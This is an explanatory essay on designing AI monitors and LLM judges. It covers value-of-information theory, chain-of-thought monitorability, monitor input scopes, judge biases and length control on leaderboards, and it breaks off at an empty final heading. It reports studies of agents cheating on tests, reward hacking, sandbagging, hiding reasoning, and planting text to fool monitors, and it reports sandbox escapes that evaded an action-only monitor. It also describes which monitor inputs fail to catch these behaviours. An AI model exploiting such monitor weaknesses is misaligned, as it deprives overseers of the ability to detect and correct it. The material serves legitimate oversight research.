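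Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared sources of information without assuming how bad each kind of error is. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first can achieve any expected losses achievable with the second. This holds whenever the second source is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could reproduce its results from the first by discarding detail or adding random noise. A summary written from a transcript alone therefore cannot be more useful to an ideal monitor than the transcript. Blackwell also proved that, in problems with two hypotheses, such as whether or not an agent misbehaved, one source is more informative than another only if the second is a garbled version of the first. Some sources cannot be ranked this way. An agent's reasoning is not a garbled version of its actions, nor the reverse,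 so if a monitor can use only one of them, the better choice may depend on how bad each kind of error is.

Good's theorem assumes that the signal is free and that the operator updates probabilities correctly and maximises expected utility. Graves (1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. But Bradley and Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result does not hold for people with imprecise probabilities, under the plausible decision rules available to them.

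Real monitors don't meet these conditions, for at least two reasons. Reading long transcripts costs money, and a language model may weigh what it reads badly. Either problem could justify withholding a signal, but neither depends on whether the signal is a collider or a post-treatment variable, so the bad-control rule is a poor guide to which signals to withhold.

### When a signal adds nothing

A causal graph can show when a harmless signal is also useless. If the variables a monitor already has as inputs block every path between a new signal and the target, the new signal adds no information about the target. This condition is called d-separation, and it uses the blocking rules for confounders, mediators and colliders. In the test-file example, if the log also contains an automatic notice that depends only on the edit to the test file, the notice adds no information for a monitor that already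 has the edit as an input.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply this test to influence diagrams, which are graphs with extra nodes for a decision and its payoff. To find out whether a signal could have value, the analyst draws an arrow from the signal to the decision and asks whether the decision and the other observations together d-separate the signal from the payoff. If they do, the signal has no value in any model with that graph; otherwise, it has value in at least one such model, though perhaps not the one that describes the actual system. Earlier researchers had proved the first claim, and Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the second, for diagrams with one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the criterion to a class of diagrams with several decisions.

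An operator decides whether to flag a transcript, and the payoff depends on that decision and on M. If the operator can't see E, B has no value, because the collider E blocks the only path from B to M. Seeing E opens the path, so B may then improve the decision. Conditioning on E also opened the path in the causal study, but there it biased the estimate.

Everitt and colleagues also use the diagrams to find which variables a decision responds to, which can include ones the decision-maker never sees. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of education, and gender has no influence on grades. The best predictor ignores gender but responds to race through the school, even though race is not an input. Similarly, a monitor that isn't shown a model's name may still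 respond to the model's identity if the writing style reveals it.

A target's Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it. Under standard assumptions, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For M, that means E and B. In *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020) tested this in simulations with an outcome and 24 candidate predictors. They measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed frequencies. In the datasets where they could compare every method, the average error was 0.0196 for a regression on the Markov blanket (about four variables), 0.0198 for one on all 24 candidates, and 0.0221 for one on the outcome's direct causes alone.

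Leaving out the outcome's effects therefore hurt prediction more than including some 20 useless variables. The comparison probably makes the larger set look better than it would in monitoring, because each dataset had 10,000 observations and the regressions had the right mathematical form, while a language model reading a long transcript has neither advantage.

### What written reasoning can add

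A monitor's designers often have to decide whether it should read the agent's chain of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much it could help an ideal monitor. In their graph, X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the target:

X → Z

X → O ← Z

X → Y ← O

The target depends only on the prompt and the output. This suits a question such as whether a piece of code bypasses its tests.

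Anwar and his co-authors compare an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. Neither sees the output. Each gives the more probable answer, and the uplift δ is the difference between the shares of cases they get right. The theorem is

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the target to someone who already knows the prompt. If the reasoning reveals nothing more, both this quantity and the uplift are zero.

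The upper limit can be far above the real uplift, as the test-file example shows. Misbehaviour is rare there, so a monitor that always answers "no" is right 95 percent of the time. Seeing the edit raises the probability of misbehaviour only to 27 percent, so "no" is still the best guess and accuracy doesn't change. Yet the edit carries about 0.06 nats of information about misbehaviour (nats measure information using natural logarithms). For an equally informative chain of thought, the formula would give an upper limit of 35 percentage points, but the real uplift would be zero. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how useful a signal is when misbehaviour is rare. An operator who reviews every transcript with a risk above 20 percent would find the edit very useful.

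Reasoning can also be closely tied to the output without helping the monitor. Anwar and colleagues split the information that the reasoning carries about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term covers features of the output that are unrelated to the target. An agent might plan its variable names at length without mentioning that it will hard-code the expected answers. An ideal monitor can benefit from the reasoning only if the reasoning carries some information about the output, but carrying such information does not guarantee a benefit.

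A practical monitor falls short of the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues model it as doing two things: predicting from the reasoning what the agent will output, and judging whether such an output has the target property. The information gap is the error in the prediction, and the elicitation error is the error in the judgement. The accuracy that the monitor loses relative to the ideal is at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

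The two errors have different remedies. A monitor that better predicts the agent's behaviour has a smaller information gap, and a copy of the agent would have none. A more capable monitor, or one with more time to think, should have a smaller elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for now, because current models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning, while misleading rationalisations have distracted monitors in several experiments. A copy of the agent would not solve that problem, and might be especially easy to persuade with its own rationalisations.

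Evidence that mutual information tracks monitoring in practice is mixed. Anwar and colleagues trained small models on tasks with a loophole and rewarded them when a monitor judged their reasoning honest. During training, the estimated mutual information between reasoning and output fell along with the monitor's accuracy on a coding task and a mathematics task, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. On a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, the correlation was about −0.1. Both results are consistent with the theory, which sets an upper limit on the information reasoning can add but does not predict how much of that information a given monitor will use.

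### When the target is intent

In Anwar and colleagues' graph, an ideal monitor that sees both the prompt and the output gains nothing from the chain of thought, because the chain of thought affects the target only through the output and the prompt blocks the remaining paths. Taken literally, this would mean that a monitor reviewing finished work doesn't need the chain of thought.

One reason to doubt that conclusion is that real monitors are not ideal. A program's code determines whether it contains a hidden flaw, but finding the flaw in the code may take days, while a sentence in the model's reasoning may reveal it at once. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that information may be easier to extract from reasoning than from outputs, and that their analysis omits this advantage.

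The assumption behind the graph can also be false. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their graph applies when the target is a property of the model or of its computation. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring for an outcome (whether the code cheats), a process (which steps the model took) and an influence (why it gave its answer). Anwar and colleagues' assumption fits outcomes but fails for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to, so the output doesn't show which happened.

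The test-file example has the same structure, because M stands for an agent that sets out to cheat, and an honest agent might make the same edit. Intent affects the reasoning and the edit separately:

reasoning ← intent → edit

An agent's intent can still affect its reasoning after the monitor has accounted for the edit, so the reasoning can provide more information. Suppose 60 percent of the cheating agents reveal a plan to cheat in their reasoning, and 2 percent of the honest ones write something that looks like such a plan. Among the 1,040 edited files in broken environments, a monitor would find suspicious reasoning from 54 cheating agents and 19 honest ones. The probability of misbehaviour would rise from 9 percent to 74 percent in those cases and fall to about 4 percent in the rest.

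Real reasoning may be much less revealing. Bürger and colleagues gave models a difficult medical-diagnosis task and varied whether the prompt included particular facts about the patient. If a model reaches the correct diagnosis with probability p1 when a fact is present and p0 when it is absent, they take the fact to have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

(p1 − p0) / p1

If the fact raised the success rate from 40 to 50 percent, for example, it must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The researchers then restricted the analysis to cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the answer without reasoning, to ensure that the reasoning wasn't just justifying an answer the model had already reached. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24 percent, but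 the reasoning almost never mentioned either. These were harmless tasks, and planning to cheat may take more explicit thought than using one fact about a patient. Even so, the results make it unsafe to treat reasoning that doesn't mention cheating as strong evidence that the model isn't cheating.

Monitoring for influence also complicates the choice between predicting and explaining, because the monitor is predicting a causal effect. The monitor can still use any signal that helps, but the researchers who establish the true rate of influence are estimating an effect, so the bad-control rule applies to them. Their experiment cannot show whether the fact influenced any single answer, as Bürger and colleagues point out, so they can test a monitor's scores only against rates across many transcripts.

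## Choosing what a monitor sees when it judges one transcript

A team can find out which inputs help a monitor by changing what it reads while keeping the monitor and the transcripts the same. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, did this at OpenAI with three sets of inputs, which they call scopes. An action-only monitor reads the agent's tool calls, the results of those calls and the final answer. A reasoning-only monitor reads only the chain of thought. An all-messages monitor reads the whole transcript, as is OpenAI's usual practice.

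### Actions, reasoning or both

The comparison needs transcripts for which the researchers know whether the agent misbehaved. Some of their coding tasks were impossible, so an agent whose program passed the tests must have cheated. In other tasks, the prompt told the agent to sabotage OpenAI's code while doing an ordinary job, and the researchers hid that instruction from the monitor. This was sensible because a real saboteur's prompt would probably contain no such instruction, so a monitor that relied on it would do well when evaluated but badly in use.

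Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of the others that it passes. The score is the product of the two, so unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. A monitor that flags half of all transcripts at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. In the test-file example, the monitor that always answers "no" scores zero despite its 95 percent accuracy. A monitor that flags every edited test file is right only 88 percent of the time but scores 0.82 × 0.88, or about 0.72.

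GPT-5 Thinking performed poorly as a monitor when it saw only an agent's actions. It did much better when it saw only the reasoning, without the tool calls or final answer, and generally did best with the whole transcript. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception among the monitored models, since it was relatively easy to judge from its actions and had the least revealing reasoning of the models tested. Monitors also missed real misbehavior in tasks where an agent only had to claim falsely that it had finished, probably because such a lie takes no written planning.

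The bad-control argument doesn't explain these results, since the most useful single input was a post-treatment variable. Good's theorem is consistent with monitors doing well when they saw the whole transcript, but it doesn't explain why seeing the agent's reasoning helped in the impossible coding tasks, where the final code should already show whether the agent cheated. The reasoning probably helped because real monitors spot an admission more easily than a trick in code.

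Final answers often omit things that the reasoning mentions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4 percent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5 percent, and in 11.8 percent neither text contained such words. Across models, the share of cases where only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent. Young's keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern". Because reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, chance matches probably lead the results to overstate somewhat how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

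### How far monitors can still rely on written reasoning

The models that Guan and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models reveal less, including GPT-6 Astra (*Astra is hard to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) similarly find that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They wrote their report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release.

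One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down at all. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) summarises AISI's measurements in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

The trend seems likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower perplexity, meaning that a model predicts text better after its initial training. Some architecture changes also improve the ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, ordinary progress in training will make written reasoning less necessary even if no developer intends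 that.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, which it called good news for monitoring, and that control declined with further training after the initial stage. By November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, but they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests gave explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models hide things unprompted.

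Falling back on monitoring actions alone is unsafe. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Experts whom AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

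This changes how much innocent-looking reasoning should count, but it is not a reason to hide the reasoning from a monitor. In the example of edited files in broken environments, 60 percent of cheating agents revealed a plan, and seeing no plan lowered the probability of misbehaviour from 9 percent to about 4 percent. Suppose instead that only 10 percent of cheating agents reveal a plan, while 2 percent of honest agents still write something similar. Suspicious reasoning would still raise the probability to 32 percent, but innocent reasoning would lower it only to 8 percent. A monitor still calibrated to the 60 percent rate would report about half the true risk for most transcripts.

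### What a judge needs besides the output

Sometimes a judge needs evidence from outside the text it is judging. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) kept the outputs fixed and changed only the accompanying material. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its sources did not give the cost. A judge that read only this careful answer found no fault in it in three runs. When the judge also had the sources, it identified a price per square foot in one of them.

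Giving judges the source document had a large effect in a test of 1,100 claims that people had already checked. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but its extra capability didn't make up for the missing document. The improvement was much smaller in some other tests, including one with long documents, where the judge may have been unable to use the document it was given.

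More context did not always help. One experiment on news summaries tested giving the judge a reference, which is a correct, human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences it wrongly flagged | Precision (share of flags that were right) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
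| The reference | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82 percent. This loss cannot be collider bias, as a graph of the task makes clear:

reference ← article → whether the sentence is accurate ← sentence

The reference is not a collider on any path here. Once the judge has the article and the sentence, the reference adds no information about whether the sentence is accurate, so an ideal judge would ignore it and do just as well as without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the real judge instead compared the two short summaries, which is easier than searching the article. An accurate sentence can then look unsupported if the reference omits that fact. They did not test this explanation separately.

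A reference had the opposite effect on questions with a single correct answer. It raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 when the judge had no other evidence, and by 0.051 when the judge already had the relevant background facts. This comparison was exploratory, and part of the gain is mechanical because a correct answer repeats the reference. The result still fits the same explanation, that matching an answer against a reference is a good shortcut when only one answer is acceptable but a bad one when many are.

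Irrelevant material can also do harm. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with a document from another item of the same type and length, the judge's false alarms rose from a baseline of 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The share of real errors it found also rose, from 61 to 76 percent, but apparently because it was flagging more text. With the true source, it found 92 percent of the errors and raised only 7.5 false alarms. The wrong document had no causal connection to the answer, so it could not have opened a path in the graph.

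Placing the true source among as many as ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering recall (the share of real errors that the judge finds) by 2 to 5 percentage points. Giving the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11 percent of the source, preserved 98 percent of the recall it had with the full source. But this raised false alarms slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and so missed the standard that the researchers had set in advance. A simpler change, numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint, reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a point.

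Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81. Only 32 met the standard set for them, although 50 results went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. Some results depend on how a program matched the judge's complaints to known errors. On one dataset, showing the judge the source raised recall by 26 points under a lenient matching rule but made no clear difference under a strict one. The gain on the 1,100 checked claims doesn't depend on matching. The damage from the reference summary appeared under both rules, but only in one dataset and with one judge.

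### Labels that change the verdict

Metadata that has no bearing on the content can still influence a judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative pieces. After each text they added an invented label. Some labels described the author as an expert, a human, a language model or unknown, others gave a date of 1950 or 2025, and others gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

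If a judge chooses the first text in 65 percent of pairs when that text is labelled 2025 and in 35 percent when it is labelled 1950, the verdict shift is 30 percentage points. The average shift was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for creative writing. The largest was 74 points, for a judge that favoured authors labelled as educated. Gender and ethnicity labels made little difference. Each figure is a difference between two overall rates, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the share of individual verdicts that changed may be higher.

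On average, the judges mentioned the labels in about 10 percent of their explanations for factual answers and 2 percent for creative writing. With factual answers, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points towards the more recent date, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Explanations can also overstate a label's influence. One judge mentioned ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations of factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. Reading explanations is therefore a poor way to find out which inputs affect a judge's choices. These judges are older models and newer ones may be less easily swayed, but a team can check its own monitor directly.

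To run the test, a team makes two copies of each transcript that differ in a single cue, such as the name of the agent's model. It then runs the monitor on both and averages the difference:

average of [score with cue A − score with cue B]

Because the team set the cue and changed nothing else, the result is the causal effect of the cue on the score, and the analysis needs no control variables. Averaging the absolute differences as well reveals shifts that cancel out in a signed average, and running the monitor twice on identical copies of a transcript shows how much scores vary by chance.

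The bad-control rule does apply to this experiment. Looking only at transcripts where the monitor's explanation mentions the cue would bias the estimate, because the explanation can depend on both the cue and other features of the transcript that affect the score. Selecting on perceived ideology biased the estimate for the Colorado judge in a similar way.

A large effect isn't always an error. If experts do write better answers, an accurate expert label is evidence of quality, and a judge that uses it may be right more often. Marioriyad and colleagues invented their labels, so using them could only add mistakes in that experiment. In practice, a team needs transcripts with known answers to learn whether a cue makes the monitor more or less accurate. It also has to decide whether the monitor should use the cue at all. Someone who wants to know how well an answer is written may not want the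 author's reputation to affect the score.

The evidence on revealing which model wrote an answer is weaker. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven models score answers to 58 questions with and without the name of the model that wrote them. They report significant bias for some judges and topics. But across their two broad categories, only 3 of 36 comparisons between judges and authors were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 2.

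### Why extra information can hurt

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) found that monitors often did better with less information. When an added input makes a monitor less accurate, the likely fault is in how the monitor uses it. Adding a bad control also makes an answer worse, but the collider bias it can cause is an error in estimating an effect, not in predicting misbehaviour.

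Filtering can test whether a monitor handles the extra material in a transcript badly. A filter that works only from the transcript can't add information about what the agent did, because its output is a garbling of the transcript in Blackwell's sense. So if the monitor improves when it reads the filtered version, it must have been using the full version badly. The extra material should also hurt a more capable monitor less.

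The practical remedy is to filter the monitor's input or improve the monitor, but the filtering shouldn't be based on causal position. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the article and the reference both came before the judged summary was scored, and neither was a collider, yet one helped greatly and the other did harm. Even the user's question could do harm. On one set of questions, a judge without the source wrongly flagged 54 percent of correct answers when it saw the question and 20 percent when it didn't, perhaps because the question prompted it to rely on its own beliefs. The two prompts were also worded differently, which may explain part of the gap.

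Signals are harder to use when an agent has designed them to mislead. While monitoring OpenAI's training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases where text in the agent's final response fooled the monitor. The text seemed intended to fool a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can also fail when the agent's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

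The agent misbehaved in 320 (68 percent) of the 472 transcripts where it edited a test file in a working environment. If 80 percent of the honest agents add a comment saying that the test contained a mistake, but only 10 percent of the cheating agents do, then seeing a comment lowers the probability of misbehaviour to 21 percent. If cheating agents learn to add the comment as often as honest ones, it no longer helps to tell them apart, and the correct probability returns to 68 percent. A monitor that still treats the comment as evidence of honesty will report 21 percent, and would be more accurate if it didn't see the comment.

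An ideal monitor would not be fooled, because it would know how often cheating agents write such comments. This is hard to know when the agent can change its behaviour. Good's theorem assumes a fixed signal, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts differently because someone is reading. This limits the advice to show a monitor everything, although the problem has nothing to do with colliders. Filtering for relevance won't solve it, because a false excuse is highly relevant to whether the agent cheated. Withholding the agent's account from one monitor may help, since that monitor would have to judge the edit without the excuse. Guan and colleagues suggest studying how monitors with different scopes disagree, and perhaps combining them.

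### Task-relevant information and double counting

Combining verdicts is a separate reason to limit what each monitor sees, and forensic scientists have already faced the same problem. In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science recommended that examiners rely only on task-relevant information, meaning what they need to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by an accepted method. A fingerprint examiner needs the prints and facts about how the police collected them, but doesn't need to know that the suspect has confessed.

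Expectations can change how a fingerprint examiner reads an ambiguous print, but there would be a problem even if examiners reasoned perfectly. A confession is often good evidence, so an examiner who takes it into account may identify the right person more often. But the jury will hear about the confession too. If the confession has already influenced the fingerprint result, a jury that treats the result as separate evidence counts the confession twice. The criminologist William Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because examiners can make the court's verdict less accurate by making their own conclusions more accurate.

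An operator who combines the scores of two monitors can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose one monitor reads an agent's actions and another reads its reasoning, and the operator treats their scores as independent evidence. In the test-file example, an edit is about 7 times as likely from a misbehaving agent as from an honest one, which raises the probability of misbehaviour from 5 percent to 27 percent. If the reasoning is uninformative, the second monitor should leave that figure unchanged. But if the second monitor also sees the edit, it will report 27 percent too, and the operator will multiply the odds by 7 twice and arrive at 72 percent.

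Both monitors in this example report the correct probability for what they have seen. The operator errs by assuming that their evidence is independent. Showing a monitor earlier verdicts or model names carries the same risk. If an operator already treats one model as more likely to cheat, and the monitor raises that model's scores for the same reason, the operator counts the model's reputation twice.

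The forensic rule is useful when someone will combine several verdicts without knowing how much evidence they share. When a single monitor makes the final decision, the rule gives no reason to withhold evidence from it. An operator with enough labelled transcripts could also fit a model that takes both scores as inputs and learns how much they overlap. Without enough labelled transcripts, the monitor can score its own evidence first, record that score, then read the rest and score the transcript again. Pardasani and Singh propose enforcing this order cryptographically, so that a judge commits to a score before it learns which model wrote the answer. Scoring twice takes more compute, but it gives the operator an independent score to combine with others and a fully informed one to use alone.

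## Comparing models: whether to adjust for length and style

Comparing two models is a causal question, because a buyer or a laboratory wants to know how the score would change if one model did the work instead of the other. The choice of model is therefore the treatment, and the bad-control rule applies. In practice, the main dispute is whether to adjust scores for length. Several leaderboards do so because human voters and automatic judges both tend to prefer longer answers, and some models write far more than others.

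People who run leaderboards have often called length a confounder. But a confounder would have to affect which model answers, and the length of an answer can't do that. The arrows run the other way:

model → length → preference

model → substance → preference

Length is therefore a mediator, and whether to hold it fixed depends on which effect the leaderboard should report.

### How leaderboards adjust for length and style

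AlpacaEval was a widely used automatic benchmark in 2024. Each model answered 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from a baseline model, giving a probability that the new answer was better. The average of these probabilities was the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

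P(judge prefers m) = logistic( θm − θb + φm tanh(d/s) + (ψm − ψb)γx )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The θ terms are the overall strengths of the model m and the baseline b. The last term allows for the difficulty γx of instruction x, which affects some models more than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φm is how strongly length sways the verdict on model m. The tanh function flattens very large differences. Setting d to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

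100 × average over x of logistic( θm − θb + (ψm − ψb)γx )

The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate is a prediction of how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and his co-authors call length a confounder in some places and a mediator in others, but they say plainly that they estimate a direct effect.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses human votes. A visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their ratings, βA − βB. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) published a method called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds four terms:

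P(A wins) = logistic( βA − βB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4 )

Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. For length, the method divides the difference by the sum of the two lengths. A gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest coefficient. With style control on, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

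Arena later also adjusted for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which another language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Style is hard to separate from substance, however. For example, very negative answers beat negative ones 65 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to mock them. Adjusting for tone denies a model credit for doing what those users asked.

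Style control is still in use. Arena published both raw and style-controlled rankings in July 2026. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, applies style control by default, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026).

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further adjustments in May 2026, for votes that the site collects by turning an ordinary chat into a contest between two models. In those votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. These adjustments are easier to defend than the one for length, because the page layout and the earlier conversation both come before the two answers and so are not results of them.

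### The total effect, the direct effect and the one people want

Let Y be the score. The total effect of replacing model A with model B is

E[Y | do(model = B)] − E[Y | do(model = A)]

The direct effect with length fixed at ℓ is

E[Y | do(model = B, length = ℓ)] − E[Y | do(model = A, length = ℓ)]

Anyone who wants the direct effect is right to condition on length, even though it is a mediator. A company whose app has room for only 100 words will impose that limit on whichever model it picks, so it should compare the models at 100 words. Someone who will use the model without limiting its length should generally look at the total effect.

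Operators also have good reason to prefer the direct effect, because a raw score is easy to game. When Dubois and colleagues prompted AlpacaEval's baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent, compared with 64.3 percent when they prompted it to give as much detail as possible. One line of prompting moved the score by 41 points, so the raw leaderboard partly ranks prompts. Controlling for length narrowed the gap, with win rates of 41.9 and 51.6 percent.

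Often, though, readers want neither effect. Suppose model A beats a baseline by 10 points: 3 from accuracy, 4 from useful detail that makes its answers longer, and 3 from padding that the judge likes. The raw score includes all 10 points. An adjustment that removes everything connected with length leaves 3. A reader who values accuracy and useful detail but not padding wants a score that includes 7. Adding two more hypothetical models shows how the choice between these scores can change a ranking.

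| Model | Accuracy | Useful detail | Padding | Raw score | Length-adjusted score | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

A is the best model for this reader, but the raw ranking puts C first and the adjusted ranking puts B first. The adjustment correctly stops C from winning on padding, but it also removes the 4 points that A earned.

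### What an estimate of the direct effect requires

Even if models are assigned to prompts at random, estimating the direct effect requires that no unrecorded variable affects both the length of an answer and the judge's preference. An unrecorded variable of this kind may also explain the birth-weight puzzle. Refusals are likely to violate this requirement. A model that declines to answer writes little and usually loses, so a regression may attribute the loss to brevity rather than to the refusal. Li and colleagues acknowledge another possible violation, a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. The explanation is then the mediator that matters and length is a result of it, so controlling for length removes part of the benefit of explaining from the model's estimated effect.

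It is also unclear what holding length constant would mean. Someone who cuts a 500-word answer to 300 words must decide which 200 to remove, and deleting repetition has a different effect from deleting a worked example. Evidence from training suggests that the choice matters a great deal. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with reinforcement learning, which improved their answers but also lengthened them. It then compared three ways of limiting length, each of which cut the text by about a third. The method that gave a bonus for brevity only to answers scoring above average kept 98 to 102 percent of the improvement in quality, while the two that mixed length into the reward itself kept 68 to 76 percent.

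The length-controlled win rate can be badly wrong when quality affects length, as an attack on AlpacaEval shows. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless an answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. Nearly all of the few remaining full-length answers were good, so the regression predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9 percent. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the latter to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

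The other requirement is overlap, which means that each model must sometimes write answers of the length at which the models are compared. If a model always writes at least 200 words more than the baseline, there are no data on how the judge would treat it at equal length, so the regression extrapolates. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap. One of the models they trained wrote answers that were on average 1,883 characters longer than before, and it gained 7 points on the length-controlled score. They thought this gain was too large given the model's results on a test with known answers. They suspected a lack of overlap but did not test for it.

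In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) made a different criticism, arguing that judges prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more information. To test length control, they had GPT-4 answer under three instructions and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human voters | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
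|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw scores were closer to the human votes every time, and Hu and colleagues concluded that length control is unreliable. That doesn't follow if the aim is to estimate a direct effect, because human votes include people's preference for longer answers and a good estimate of the direct effect should therefore differ from them. The main evidence for length control has the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues found that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but Arena's votes also measure a total effect. The higher correlation suggests that the automatic judge rewarded length more than human voters did, but it does not establish that the adjusted score measures quality at equal length.

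### What 137,293 French votes show

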